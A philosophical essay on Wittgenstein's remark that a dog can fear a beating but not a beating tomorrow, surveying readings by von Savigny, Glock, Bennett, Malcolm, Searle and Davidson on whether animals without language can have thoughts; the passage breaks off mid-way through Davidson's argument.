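# Can a creature without language fear what will happen tomorrow? Wittgenstein's dog and the attribution of minds

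## What Wittgenstein wrote about the dog

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) was a Viennese philosopher who taught at Cambridge and whose later work was mainly about language and the mind. A few of his late remarks are about animals, and philosophers still return to one of them when they argue about whether a creature without language can believe, fear or intend anything. The remark is §650 of *Philosophical Investigations*, which came out two years after his death and which scholars now usually read in the revised edition (Wittgenstein, 2009). He observes that we talk of a dog fearing a beating from his master, but that we don't say "he is afraid his master will beat him tomorrow". He asks "Why not?" but gives no answer, and the next remark is about a person who remembers having wanted to stay somewhere longer.

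Wittgenstein accepts that we ascribe fear to dogs and sees nothing wrong with doing so. The difficulty arises when we add the word "tomorrow" and say that the dog fears what will happen then.

A *mental predicate* is a word or phrase that ascribes a state of mind, such as "is afraid", "believes that" or "intends to". Some mental predicates, such as "is in pain", can stand alone. Others need a clause after them, and philosophers say that these ascribe a *propositional attitude*, which is a state such as belief, fear or hope whose object a "that" clause can express. The clause gives the *content* of the state. The dog's attitude is fear, and the content of his fear is that his master will beat him. Adding "tomorrow" changes the content but not the attitude.

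A concept is what a creature needs to think of things as being of a certain kind. The content "his master will beat him" seems to require at least two concepts, *master* and *beating*. A dog can certainly tell his master from strangers, but philosophers disagree about whether that ability is enough for having the concept, and Wittgenstein doesn't discuss the question in §650.

### The remarks around §650

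The *Investigations* consists of numbered remarks, some only a line long. In the preface to the German text, *Philosophische Untersuchungen*, Wittgenstein compares them to landscape sketches made on long and tangled journeys, and calls the book really only an album. §650 is therefore not a step in a proof, but the remarks near it still matter because they deal with the same subject.

The surrounding remarks, from about §633 to §660, concern intention and memory. Suppose somebody interrupts you and later asks what you were going to say. You know at once, but when you look for what you know it from, you find only scraps. Wittgenstein compares this to a snapshot in which only a hand, part of a face and a hat are visible, although you are quite certain what the whole picture represents (§635). He looks for an inner experience that would be the intending, and finds that every candidate fails.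 He asks, for example, what would make a particular tickle the intention, even if it came with every intention you had (§646).

Then, in §647, he asks what the natural expression of an intention is, and answers that we should look at a cat when it stalks a bird, or at a beast that wants to escape. After failing to find the intention by looking inward, he finds it in an animal's visible behavior. A note in brackets connects this with his remarks on sensations. In §244 he had suggested how a child might learn the word "pain". The child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and later sentences, which replace the crying without describing it. If intention works in a similar way, then "I'm going to catch it" is related to stalking roughly as "it hurts" is related to crying. On this account, we have as much reason to attribute intentions to a cat as pains, even though it can't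 put either into words.

§649 points the other way. An imagined questioner asks whether someone who has learned no language is therefore unable to have certain memories. Wittgenstein replies that of course such a person cannot have "linguistic memories, linguistic wishes or fears, and so on". By itself this is close to a tautology, but it gains some force from the next sentence, where he denies that memories in language are "mere threadbare representations of the real experiences". He is rejecting the view that a wish or fear is complete before it is put into words, and that the words are only a thin copy of it. On that view, a dog could have the whole fear about tomorrow and lack only the words, but Wittgenstein holds that the words are sometimes part of the experience.

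Wittgenstein mentions the dog next. This order suggests that fear of tomorrow's beating is his example of a linguistic fear, and that is probably the right reading. But he does not say so, and he offers no test for telling linguistic fears from other fears. Most of the later argument is about that missing test.

### The day after tomorrow

Wittgenstein returned to the dog in material that older editions print as "Part II" of the *Investigations*. The 2009 editors call it *Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment* and warn that it is work in progress. Most of it comes from manuscripts he wrote between October 1948 and the spring of 1949.

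The passage opens with "One can imagine an animal angry, fearful, sad, joyful, startled." Wittgenstein then asks whether one can imagine an animal hopeful, and why not. A dog believes that his master is at the door, he writes, but can he also believe that his master will come the day after tomorrow? Wittgenstein asks what the dog cannot do here, then asks "How do I do it?" and does not know what to answer.

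The failure is instructive. If believing that someone will come the day after tomorrow were an inner performance, he ought to be able to catch himself at it, and then he could tell us that dogs can't manage it. He catches nothing. What he does have is a language with the words "the day after tomorrow" in it, and all that people do with such words. They promise visits, cross days off a calendar, and complain on Thursday that nobody came on Wednesday. (These examples are not his, and he gives none.)

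Wittgenstein is more definite about hope. He asks whether only those who can talk can hope, and answers that only those who have mastered the use of a language can, because the manifestations of hope are "modifications of this complicated form of life". A *form of life* is the set of shared activities and reactions within which the words of a language are used. Wittgenstein writes in §19 that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life, and in §241 that the agreement people have in their language is an agreement in form of life, not in opinions. Peter Hacker, one of the editors of the 2009 edition, points out that the phrase is not a technical term and that Wittgenstein did not invent it. Physiologists of the 1830s and 1840s used it for kinds of animal life. A dog has a form of life in their sense, but Wittgenstein holds that hope belongs to a form of life that includes language.

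He compares hope to a concept that refers to some characteristic of human handwriting, which has no application to beings that do not write. His next remarks, on grief, may show what he means. He suggests that grief is a pattern that recurs with variations in the tapestry of life. We can say that a man felt violent pain for a second, but it sounds odd to say that he felt deep grief for a second. Presumably, whether a state is hope also depends on a good deal of what comes before and after it, and in a human life much of this is talk.

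So the opening of the fragment contains both a limit on content and a limit on attitude. The dog's difficulty with the day after tomorrow is one of content, since Wittgenstein allows him beliefs, including one about his master. With hope, the problem is the attitude itself. Wittgenstein would refuse the word even for a dog hoping that his master would open the door this minute, though that content is as simple as any. §650 involves only the limit on content, because fear is on his list of things we can imagine in an animal.

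Andrés Crelier's *Wittgenstein y la atribución de estados mentales a animales no humanos* (2022) also separates attitude from content. Crelier reads Wittgenstein as a gradualist about both. On this reading, we can ascribe simple attitudes and contents to animals but not complex ones, and in between are grey areas where we don't know how to go on. Gradualism suits the content cases, where we can easily imagine steps from "now" to "soon" to "tomorrow".

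Gradualism fits hope less well, because Wittgenstein requires mastery of a language for hope and mentions no simpler form of it. Crelier suggests translating the German *hoffend* more softly, as something closer to "expecting", which would bring the attitude nearer to something concrete and immediate. But German has another verb for expecting, *erwarten*, and Crelier concedes that even on the softer translation the dog cannot have the attitude.

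### Pretence and pain

In §250 Wittgenstein asks why a dog can't simulate pain, and whether it is too honest. The joke has a point, because a creature that cannot pretend is not being honest either. He says one could perhaps teach a dog to howl on particular occasions as if it were in pain, but "the right surroundings for this behaviour to be real simulation" would still be missing. Just before this, he calls lying a language-game that has to be learned like any other. A language-game is a stretch of talk together with the activities that belong to it. He thinks people need the right surroundings too, since even a person's momentary intention to pretend to be unwell requires a background (§638).

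Wittgenstein allows that animals can have real pain, though his standard is human. According to §281, we can say that something has sensations, sees, is blind, or is conscious or unconscious only if it is a living human being or "resembles (behaves like)" one. In §284 he writes that if we try to imagine a stone having sensations, we wonder how anyone could get the idea, but when we look at a wriggling fly, "pain seems able to get a foothold here". Crelier thinks one could take §281 as an argument by analogy, from human behaviour to similar behaviour in animals. But the fly example counts against any inference in such a case, since the difficulty vanishes as soon as one looks.

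The fly's behaviour is a *criterion*, Wittgenstein's term for something that counts as grounds for applying a word because of what the word means. If a dog puts his tail between his legs and hides under a chair when his master raises his hand, that behaviour is a criterion for saying that the dog is afraid. A faster heartbeat may also accompany fear, but somebody had to discover that, and could do so only if they already knew which dogs were frightened.

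This yields an answer to "Why not?", though Wittgenstein never states it. Hiding under the chair is a criterion for fearing a beating, but nothing in that behaviour corresponds to "tomorrow". Commentators disagree about whether the dog lacks an ability or the social setting that would give the ability its sense.

### No mind, or no use for the sentence

Wittgenstein grants animals anger, fear, sadness, joy, pain, intention and the belief that their master is at the door. He does not grant them hope, pretence, or beliefs and fears about later days. His view is therefore very different from the view that animals have no minds.

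Some readers nevertheless attribute the stronger claim to Wittgenstein, based on his argument against a private language. He imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" whenever a certain sensation recurs, with only his own impression to connect the sign to the sensation (§258). He could not tell whether he remembered the connection correctly or only seemed to, so there would be no such thing as using "S" correctly. Bernard Rollin, as Crelier reports, concludes that thinking requires public signs and that animals cannot think because they have none. Crelier, following the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock, replies that the argument, if it works, rules out only a language that nobody else could in principle understand, and does not show that all thought depends on language. This reply seems right, and the stalking cat would be hard to explain otherwise.

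§650 is better read as a *grammatical remark*, a reminder of how we use a word rather than a report of fact. Wittgenstein compares "Sensations are private" to "One plays patience by oneself" (§248). No survey of card players would bear on the second sentence, even though it looks like a finding about them. In the same way, "a dog does not fear that his master will beat him tomorrow" reminds us that we have no use for the sentence "he fears that his master will beat him tomorrow" when talking about a dog. It does not imply that the dog has considered tomorrow and stayed calm.

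One difficulty with this is that dog owners do sometimes say such things, and Wittgenstein gives no evidence about who "we" are. Another is that §650 concerns what we say, while the fragment concerns what the dog *can* believe and what he cannot do, which sounds much more like a question about dogs. Usage can also change. If some animal did things today that made sense only in view of tomorrow, people might well find a use for the sentence.

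Philosophers have taken three positions on what animals can think. According to what Glock calls *lingualism*, a creature without language has no beliefs, desires or intentions, so even "he believes his master is at the door" is at best a manner of speaking. On the *intermediate view*, animals have simple thoughts, but only those their behaviour can show. According to *mentalism*, also Glock's term, animal thoughts differ from human ones only in degree.

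## The view that animals have only the thoughts their behaviour can show

The intermediate view stays closest to what Wittgenstein wrote, because it keeps the dog's fear of a beating and drops his fear of a beating tomorrow. Wittgenstein gave no argument for drawing the line there. Several commentators have supplied one, which Crelier calls the ability approach, since it makes our right to ascribe a thought depend on what the creature is able to express. Written out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

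1. We may ascribe a thought to a creature only if the creature could show, by something it does, that it has this thought and not one of its near neighbours.
2. A dog who tucks in his tail and hides under a chair when his master raises a hand shows fear that his master will beat him.
3. Nothing a dog does shows fear that his master will beat him tomorrow, as against fear that his master will beat him now.
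4. So we may say that the dog fears a beating, but we have no footing for saying that he fears one tomorrow.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute. Premise 3 is a claim about dogs that someone who knew more about them might be able to refute. The argument depends mainly on premise 1, which requires behaviour that distinguishes the thought from others, not just behaviour that fits it. Cowering fits a fear of tomorrow's beating, since a dog with that fear might well cower, but it doesn't distinguish that fear from others.

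Crelier reports that Eike von Savigny, a German philosopher who wrote a detailed commentary on the *Investigations*, draws a further conclusion: if "tomorrow" has no place in the content of the dog's fear, neither does "now". We can say that the dog now fears that his master will beat him, where "now" dates the fear, but not that the dog fears that his master will beat him now, where "now" is part of what he fears. Von Savigny holds that we may add a detail to the content only where some contrasting detail could have stood in its place. The fact that the dog cowers when the hand goes up, and not an hour earlier, shows only when he is afraid, not that he takes the beating to be imminent.

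The word "could" in premise 1 also matters, because the premise is about the dog's repertoire, regardless of what he manages to do at a given moment. A muzzled dog on a short chain can do very little, but nobody concludes that he has stopped being afraid.

Premise 1 also doesn't mention language. This is another reason why Rollin's inference from the private language argument to the conclusion that animals have no minds fails. Even if applying concepts requires public criteria, wordless behaviour can supply some of them. Joseph Lynch, in *Wittgenstein and Animal Minds*, adds Patricia Hanna's argument that talk of pain depends on wordless pain behaviour, which dogs have. If people occasionally said "I'm in pain" but never cried, moaned or did anything else that comes naturally to a creature in pain, we could not take their words to mean what ours mean.

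### Showing a thought and having it

The argument's conclusion is only about what we may say, so someone could accept all four steps and still suspect that the dog lies in his basket dreading tomorrow without showing it. To rule this out, a defender of the intermediate view needs the stronger principle that a creature cannot have a thought it has no way of showing.

In *Thought, Language and Animals*, Glock (2024) defends what he takes to be Wittgenstein's basic idea, that the capacity to have a thought is conceptually tied to the capacity to display it in behaviour. He rejects such a tie to language as such or to particular events in the nervous system. Animals can therefore have simple thoughts, because they can display them. Crelier describes this as a layered view, in which infants and animals share with adult speakers a set of mental abilities that do not depend on language, and speakers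 add others.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Thoughtful Brutes* (1988), is less sure. He agrees that we shouldn't separate having a thought from being able to show it, but admits he doesn't know what connects them. John Searle, an American philosopher of mind, rejects any principle of this sort, which he thinks he finds in Donald Davidson's arguments against animal thought. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, he objects that a lack of proof of what a creature thinks does not prove that it thinks nothing.

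That objection has force if the thought is merely hidden from us, but the dog's supposed fear about tomorrow would make no difference to anything he could ever do, including what he eats, where he sleeps and whether he lets his master near him. It is then unclear what would make it a fear about tomorrow rather than about Thursday. A feeling of dread could not make it so, for the same reason that a tickle could not be an intention in Wittgenstein's example. Someone who identifies thoughts with brain states can still answer that a difference in the brain is enough. So the principle is plausible, but these arguments don't prove it.

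### A dog who fasts before a beating

Von Savigny asks what a dog would have to do to show the difference between the two fears, and imagines a dog that does it. This dog has learned that a beating hurts less if he drinks a lot of water just before it, or eats little the day before. He knows that wrecking the rose bushes makes his master angry, and that his master visits the roses in fine weather but not in bad.

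Suppose the dog has wrecked the roses. If the sun is shining and he drinks a great deal of water, this could express fear that his master will beat him now. If the weather is bad and he refuses his food, it could express fear that his master will beat him the next day. (The second case needs a little help. Rain today means only that the master won't come today, so the dog must also expect the weather to clear.)

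The example works because the same event calls for different preparations depending on when it is due, so the dog's behaviour can distinguish a beating today from a beating tomorrow without words. If we accept the case, fearing what will happen tomorrow does not in principle require language. Language is a practical requirement only for creatures that have no other way of making the distinction.

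Bennett (1986), in *Preface of second edition of Rationality*, suggests a useful test for whether wordless behaviour justifies us in ascribing a thought that involves a certain concept. The answer depends partly on whether we need that concept to describe the pattern of behaviour. The dog as described so far fails this test, because we can describe what he does without the concept of tomorrow. After wrecking the roses, he drinks when it is sunny and fasts when it rains, and these could be two habits.

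Suppose the dog also refuses food after biting the postman, who only ever complains the following morning, and on evenings when his master takes the stick out of the cupboard and leaves it by the door. Suppose he eats normally if his master then leaves on a journey. The evenings when he refuses food have nothing in common except that a beating is due the next day, and we would have trouble describing the pattern without saying so. On this view, the dog's behaviour would then show that he fears a beating tomorrow.

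A sceptic could still say that the improved dog's fasting has a point which he doesn't grasp. In *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, Daniel Dennett describes how some gazelles leap high into the air while a predator is chasing them. Only strong animals can do this safely, and predators tend to leave them alone, but neither the gazelle nor the lion has to understand why this works. There is a reason for the leaping, but it isn't the gazelle's reason. The dog's fasting is harder to explain in this way, because he has learned when to fast, extends the fasting to new situations, and stops when the danger has passed. Bennett regards this sort of rapid adjustment to circumstances as the mark of intentional behaviour.

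Von Savigny doubts that there are any dogs like his. According to Crelier, he thinks that as we ascribe richer contents, we reach a point where the ascription makes sense only if the creature has mastered a language. This happens with "tomorrow", which contrasts not only with "now" but also with "the day after tomorrow" and "next week", while the dog has one remedy for one interval. To show that he feared a beating in two days' time, the dog would have to put off his fast until the following day, or know of another remedy that took two days to work. Even this would show only that he feared a beating, and he would have to do something else entirely to show that he expected a visitor tomorrow.

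People avoid this labour because they can use the same word in sentences about anything. Bennett points out that our sentences consist of meaningful parts that we can recombine almost without limit, while the signals of other animals are whole utterances. He treats the honeybee as a partial exception. The angle between the axis of her dance and the direction of gravity matches the angle at the hive between the food and the sun, so she can signal a great many directions. Similarly, an animal whose preparations for an event varied smoothly with the time remaining might show a great many intervals, but only for that event.

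Attitudes raise a similar difficulty. A dog wags his tail when his master picks up the lead, so he seems to expect a walk. The master stops to talk on the telephone and the dog wags frantically, so perhaps he is waiting impatiently. If the call drags on, we might call him disappointed. In "Keine Hoffnung für Hunde" ("No Hope for Dogs", 2016), von Savigny concedes that we can talk like this, but nothing the dog does settles which description is right. To hope for something, rather than count on it or long for it, a creature would have to be able to show the difference, and he thinks this takes words.

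### Bennett on yesterday and always

Bennett had defended a limit of this kind half a century earlier. In 1963, while working on Kant, he asked why an amoeba that oozes north, away from a drop of acid, isn't showing that it thinks there is acid to the south. He had no answer, so he wrote *Rationality* (1964) to find one.

The book starts with honeybees, whose dances Bennett takes to be plainly not rational, and makes imaginary additions to them until they are. An early addition, as Dennett describes it, is a way of objecting, some recognisable performance that the bees give if and only if they have observed a breach of the rules of dancing. Bennett then gives them dances about the past and the future, dances about danger as well as food, and dances with parts that recombine, so that a bee could convey that there will be danger at a certain place. In the end the bees can give each other reasons,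 which requires statements about the past and about what is always so.

Bennett concluded that the ability to think beyond the present and the particular separates us from other animals. A creature without language cannot show beliefs about the past or general beliefs, and he inferred that it cannot have them. He also argued that each kind of belief requires the other.

Bennett's later lecture gives the example of a dog that hides from a man who looks like someone who kicked it yesterday. It is enough to suppose the dog thinks *this man* is dangerous. We don't have to credit it with the thought that someone like him kicked it yesterday, or that all such people are dangerous. Yesterday's kick explains why the dog thinks the man is dangerous, but it need not be part of what the dog thinks. To express the other two beliefs, the dog would need something like a past tense for the first and something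 like the word "all" for the second.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the 1964 argument slightly differently. In its version, animals cannot express beliefs about the past and general beliefs separately, so they cannot have them as separate states of mind. This inference applies premise 1 to a pair of beliefs. The idea is presumably that yesterday's kick gives the dog a reason to hide only if people like that tend to kick again, so its hiding could never be evidence for one belief without the other.

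Having some language is not enough for Bennett. He imagines a creature called the Describer, who quickly and accurately describes whatever is in front of him but can do nothing else with words. Bennett finds the Describer more like a Geiger counter than like one of us. He thinks the chimpanzees whom the psychologist David Premack taught to make sentences out of coloured plaques were similarly limited. Their requests called for immediate action, and their statements described their immediate surroundings.

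This applies less than one might expect to the dog who fears tomorrow's beating, because that fear is neither about the past nor general. Bennett even says that the thoughts the chimpanzees expressed concerned the present or future. A wordless thought about tomorrow should also be easier to show than one about yesterday, because a creature can prepare for a beating tomorrow, as von Savigny's dog does, but can do nothing about a beating yesterday. So even if Bennett is right about thoughts of the past, it wouldn't follow that Wittgenstein was right about fear of tomorrow.

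Bennett retracted the argument in 1976, said ten years later that the retraction had been too hasty, and by 1988 was calling the argument a "hunch".

### Malcolm's cat and Searle's calendar

Norman Malcolm, a student of Wittgenstein's, distinguished thinking that something is so from having the thought that it is so. In "Thoughtless Brutes" (1973) he describes a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment to a nearby maple. The dog goes to the oak, looks up into the branches and barks. We would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm, unlike Descartes, agrees. But he would not say that the dog *has the thought* that the cat is up the oak. As Tove Österman explains in *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human*, that would imply that the dog frames a proposition. Someone running for a bus thinks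 that it is about to leave, even if the thought doesn't cross her mind. According to Malcolm, dogs think only in this way.

In a later passage that Österman quotes, Malcolm considers a cat watching a mouse hole. He writes that if we say she believes a mouse may come out, we are only placing what she does in "the larger pattern of cat-seeking-mouse behaviour". For Malcolm, the belief is this behaviour in these circumstances, not a cause of it. Glock and Bennett could not say this, since they hold that behaviour shows a belief or gives grounds for ascribing it.

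Lynch finds Malcolm's distinction hard to sustain, because Malcolm declines to say what thoughts in general are. Lynch cites Sultan, a chimpanzee who had two hollow sticks, each too short to reach a banana, and learned to fit them together to reach it. The philosopher Gareth Matthews holds that Sultan had the thoughts that the sticks would fit together and that the double stick would reach. Malcolm could reply that Sultan merely *thinks that* these things are so, without having the thoughts. But if Malcolm would say this about any behaviour, Lynch says, he has connected thought with language by stipulation.

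Malcolm's distinction doesn't explain §650. Someone absorbed in a film can fear a beating tomorrow without any thought of it passing through her mind. So "he fears that his master will beat him tomorrow" need not ascribe to the dog anything that Malcolm reserves for speakers. To reject the sentence, Malcolm needs premise 3, that there is no larger pattern of dogs dealing with tomorrow's beatings into which we could fit what this dog does.

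Searle's contribution is a list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four sorts of fact about which he thinks animals cannot think or reason, because they lack the linguistic abilities required:

- facts that depend on institutions, such as facts about money or marriages
- facts about the distant past, such as what happened before the animal was born
- logically complex facts, such as what would have happened if something else had
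- facts that one can represent only in a system of symbols, such as facts about the days of the week

Searle is an unusual ally because he doesn't accept premise 1. He is convinced that animals have beliefs and desires, but he bases this on the similarity between their sense organs and ours, and thinks behaviour by itself has little to do with it. He reaches his limit on animal thought by asking what it takes to represent a certain kind of fact.

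The days of the week are Searle's clearest case. A day is a Tuesday only by a convention of counting days in sevens. A dog may get excited every Tuesday when the dustcart comes, but nothing he does will distinguish the belief that it is Tuesday from the belief that the dustcart is coming. Tomorrow, by contrast, would come even if nobody had ever made a calendar. Searle's list therefore gives us a good reason to deny that the dog fears a beating on Tuesday, but a much weaker one to deny that he fears a beating tomorrow.

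### A missing ability or a missing society

Von Savigny has some sympathy for the ability approach but thinks it doesn't go deep enough. His own reading of Wittgenstein starts from the remark that a dog trained to howl as if in pain would still lack the right surroundings for pretence. He takes these surroundings to be social. In support he cites §268, where Wittgenstein asks why his right hand can't give his left hand money. The right hand can put money into the left and write a deed of gift, and the left can write a receipt, but the practical consequences would not be those of a gift. Von Savigny understands these consequences as rights and responsibilities that people recognise in one another. If we find out that a dog howls only because someone trained it to, we don't reproach the dog as we would reproach a person who had put on an act to deceive us.

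On this reading, a single piece of behaviour is never enough to show a thought. It has to belong to a pattern in what Wittgenstein calls the tapestry of life, and one pattern can lie beneath another, as pain can lie beneath the effort to suppress it. Language matters because no other behaviour is varied enough to provide all the social reactions that many of these patterns involve, not because it has a special power to make thought possible. Even the improved dog, who fasts on all the right occasions, would presumably not count as fearing tomorrow's beating, because he can't ask for it to be put off or protest if it comes a day early.

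Crelier reports Glock's replies from a 2017 essay. Wittgenstein pays no special attention to animals' social lives when he writes about what we can ascribe to them. He doesn't, for example, distinguish wolves, which hunt together, from bears, which live alone. Glock takes Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can be neither a hypocrite nor sincere to mean that the dog lacks the ability to try to deceive.

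Neither reply persuades Crelier. Wittgenstein avoids general classifications, so we can infer little from his silence about wolves and bears. And a creature can't try to deceive anyone unless it understands the social situation in which deceiving takes place, so in this case lacking the ability is the same as lacking a grasp of the context.

But Crelier also thinks that von Savigny generalises too far. Suppose a dog wants his bone and believes that it is buried next to the tree. We expect him to dig there, and if he didn't, we would begin to doubt that he had the belief. We expect his beliefs, desires and actions to cohere, but he has no obligation to anyone to make them do so. Some philosophers extend the social requirement even to pain, and say that a newborn's pain lacks the significance that pain has for adult speakers. Crelier objects that it would then be wrong to use our ordinary word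 "pain" for a small child who has hurt himself and is screaming, and nobody believes that this is wrong. He keeps the ability approach as the general framework, and brings in social context where a particular ability, such as pretending, requires it.

This distinction seems right, and fearing tomorrow's storm belongs with looking for a bone rather than with pretending to be in pain, because the behaviour that shows the fear need not involve anyone else. A man alone on an island who expects a storm tomorrow hauls his boat up the beach today. He probably learned to think about tomorrow from other people, but he can show his fear without them. The social reading explains very well why dogs can't pretend, but it gives no good reason why they couldn't fear what will happen tomorrow.

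### A reminder about words, or a claim about dogs

On both of these readings the dog lacks something, but on another reading §650 is a grammatical remark and attributes no deficiency to dogs.

Suppose we tell our friend Daniel that his dog cannot expect him home the day after tomorrow. He says that she is very clever and he could train her to, and we say that he couldn't. Soon we are all arguing about animal psychology, and Daniel has decided that we think dogs have no inner lives. According to the grammatical reading, our mistake was to contradict him, because we then treated the remark as a hypothesis that a sufficiently clever dog could refute. We should have asked him what he would count as her expecting him the day after tomorrow, rather than being excited in a general way. In our own case we count such things as knowing the days of the week and looking at a calendar. Wittgenstein describes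 this sort of mistake in §308, where the decisive step in a conjuring trick is the one that seemed quite innocent, and he ends up seeming to have denied mental processes, which he never wanted to do.

We have good reason to ask Daniel that question first, because unless he can answer it, we could watch his dog all week and learn nothing about whether he is right.

It is harder to say whether new facts about dogs could overturn a reminder about the use of words. They could not overturn "One plays patience by oneself", because if we saw two people playing, we would say that it was some other game. But if the improved version of von Savigny's dog really turned up, we would still call him a dog and call what he felt fear. Most of us, I suspect Daniel included, would say that the dog was afraid his master would beat him tomorrow, and we would be using "tomorrow" in its usual sense.

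So §650 combines a grammatical rule with an assumption about animals. The rule is that we say a creature fears something will happen tomorrow only where something it does could single out tomorrow. The assumption is that dogs do nothing of the kind. A discovery about dogs could easily refute the assumption, though not the rule, and we would then have a use for saying that a dog fears what will happen tomorrow. Wittgenstein allows for this kind of change in §142, where he says that our practice of weighing cheese to fix its price would lose its point if lumps often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. Lynch suspects that Wittgenstein kept to particular examples, and never made the general claim that animals are incapable of long-term expectations, because somebody might then produce wordless evidence of such an expectation.

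The grammatical reading works better for hope. Rollin, whom Lynch quotes, asks what else we can say of a dog who sits at attention while we eat, except that he hopes for a scrap. Rollin and Wittgenstein could watch the same dog and agree on everything it does, but they would still disagree about whether to call it hope, and more observation wouldn't settle the matter. The disagreement about tomorrow is different because it depends on whether any dog does what von Savigny's dog does.

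A brain scan alone therefore could not overturn §650. As Bennett observes, we can link brain states to states of mind only through behaviour, just as with the frightened dog's faster heartbeat. Before a scan could count against §650, some dog would have to do something today that made sense only as preparation for tomorrow's beating.

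## The view that nothing without language has thoughts

The intermediate view denies only that Wittgenstein's dog can have thoughts about tomorrow, while lingualism denies that he has any thoughts at all. If a creature without language believes nothing, then the dog cannot fear that his master will beat him, now or at any other time, because such a fear has a content just as a belief does. A lingualist can admit that the dog cowers, that his heart races and even that he feels dreadful. She denies only that he is in a state that could turn out right or wrong about what his master will do. On this view, we say "a dog is afraid his master will beat him" much as we say that a car doesn't want to start.

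In *Thought and Action* (1959), the English philosopher Stuart Hampshire discussed a question close to Wittgenstein's. He held that it makes no sense to say that an animal remembers the order in which things happened, or expects them to happen in a certain order, because it has no concept of order. That would explain the trouble with "tomorrow", which places one event after others. But Hampshire thought that animals lack the concept of order because they lack concepts altogether, so on his view a dog also lacks the concepts *master* and *beating*. He had little to say to someone who doubts that animals lack concepts. Von Savigny's fasting dog certainly acts differently depending on the order of events, but whether that counts as having a concept of order is the point in dispute.

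In *Interests and Rights* (1980), the American philosopher R. G. Frey argued that animals have no beliefs or desires. According to Frey, a collector wants a Gutenberg Bible because he believes that his collection lacks one, and to believe this is to believe that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. Frey held that a dog can't believe that any sentence is true, so it has no beliefs, and without beliefs it has no desires. He inferred that animals also have no interests, in the sense of "interest" that depends on wanting something. A dog needs water, but a tractor also needs oil, and nobody thinks this gives the tractor a claim on us. Frey was arguing against the view that animals have moral rights because they have interests.

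The argument is weakest where it equates believing something with holding a sentence true. Tom Regan, who defended animal rights against Frey, objected that if the two were the same, a child could never learn to talk. To learn the word "ball", she must already believe that this is the thing her mother means, before there is any sentence she holds true. A dog also doesn't seem to need a belief about what he lacks in order to want to go out.

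### A belief about a tree

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) argued for this view in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), without relying on Frey's equation. He had given the later paper as a lecture under the title "Why Animals Can't Think". Unlike Frey, he drew no moral conclusion from the view. He saw no reason to treat creatures without thought or language less kindly than others, "quite the contrary".

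Davidson claims that a creature has no thoughts unless it has a language. By "thoughts" he means all propositional attitudes, including fears. He also claims that having a language means, above all, being able to interpret what others say and think. He doesn't hold that thinking is a sort of silent talking, or that we can think only what we can say.

Davidson starts with Malcolm's dog, which barks up the oak when the cat is in the maple. He asks which of several rival wordings would state the dog's belief, and then whether the dog can believe anything about a tree. He thinks this would require many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. The dog need not have any particular belief on this list, but if it has none of them, we have no reason to say that its belief is about a tree. The view that a belief has its content only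 through its connections with many others is called *holism*. In "Thought and Talk", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Davidson requires "endless true beliefs about the subject matter". Without them, he thinks, nothing would make the dog's belief a belief about a cat rather than about a cat's surface or a stage in a cat's history.

Davidson applies this to fear as well. Fearing, hoping or doubting that the cat has gone up the oak requires the same background beliefs as believing it. The beaten dog would therefore need many beliefs about masters, hands, sticks and pain before he could fear that his master will beat him. Some of these would have to be general, and Davidson doubts that any behaviour short of speech could justify ascribing general beliefs. Bennett had a similar worry about "all", but he concluded that animals have only particular beliefs about the present.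 If holism is right, they can't have those without general beliefs.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that holism this strong has an implausible consequence. No two people share all their beliefs about trees, so it would seem to follow that no two people ever have beliefs about the same thing. But a botanist and a four-year-old can both believe that the cat is up the oak.

Davidson can reply that he never required a fixed list. The botanist and the child may share only some of their beliefs about trees, and that may be enough. This is fair, but it also strengthens the case for the dog, who behaves as if he believes that trees are solid and that cats can climb them but he can't. If partial overlap is enough, Davidson has to say how much overlap a creature needs to have any thoughts at all, and he doesn't. Glock (2000) concludes in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, rightly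 it seems to me, that holism bears on how far thought requires language but doesn't rule out simple thoughts in animals. Holism also explains why our ascriptions to animals sound slightly off, since a word like "tree" is connected to other words in ways that go well beyond anything the dog does.

In this milder form, holism helps explain why we might say that a dog fears a beating but not that it fears a beating tomorrow. Fearing a beating requires some beliefs about masters and pain, and fearing one tomorrow also requires some grasp that today will end and another day will follow. Murphy, in *Donald Davidson*, a teaching note on "Rational Animals", reads the essay as an explanation and defence of Wittgenstein's remark about the dog. That reading fits mild holism but not Davidson's own conclusion, which rules out every fear with a content and so can't explain why Wittgenstein accepted the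 dog's fear of a beating but not its fear of a beating tomorrow.

Davidson admits that holism doesn't prove his case. He thinks it suggests only that there can't be *much* thought without language. He also knows that we explain and predict what dogs do by ascribing beliefs to them, and that we have no practical alternative. But he argues that a useful ascription can still be false. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might be justified, though wrong, in explaining a missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy the aeroplane and believes that this is the way to do it.

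With the missile, though, we can replace the ascription with a better explanation, which is that its engineers really did have a desire and a belief of this sort. Davidson concedes that we often have no better explanation for what animals do, and that their behaviour is far more like ours than a missile's is. So he needs a separate reason for thinking that the dog, like the missile, has no thoughts.

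### Believing, and knowing what a belief is

The reason he offers is his main argument. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out its premises, which together with the conclusion run as follows:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has a language.
4. So a creature that has any propositional attitude has a language.

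Premise 1 follows from what Davidson says about fear and its background, and few people dispute it. Premise 2 is much more surprising. It requires that a dog who believes his master is at the door have the concepts *master* and *door*, and also the idea of someone's taking something to be so. Davidson thinks that even the simple thinking Malcolm allowed to dogs requires the concept of a thought, so a creature without language can't think at all. He means that a believer must be able to have beliefs about beliefs, though he needn't be having one all the time.

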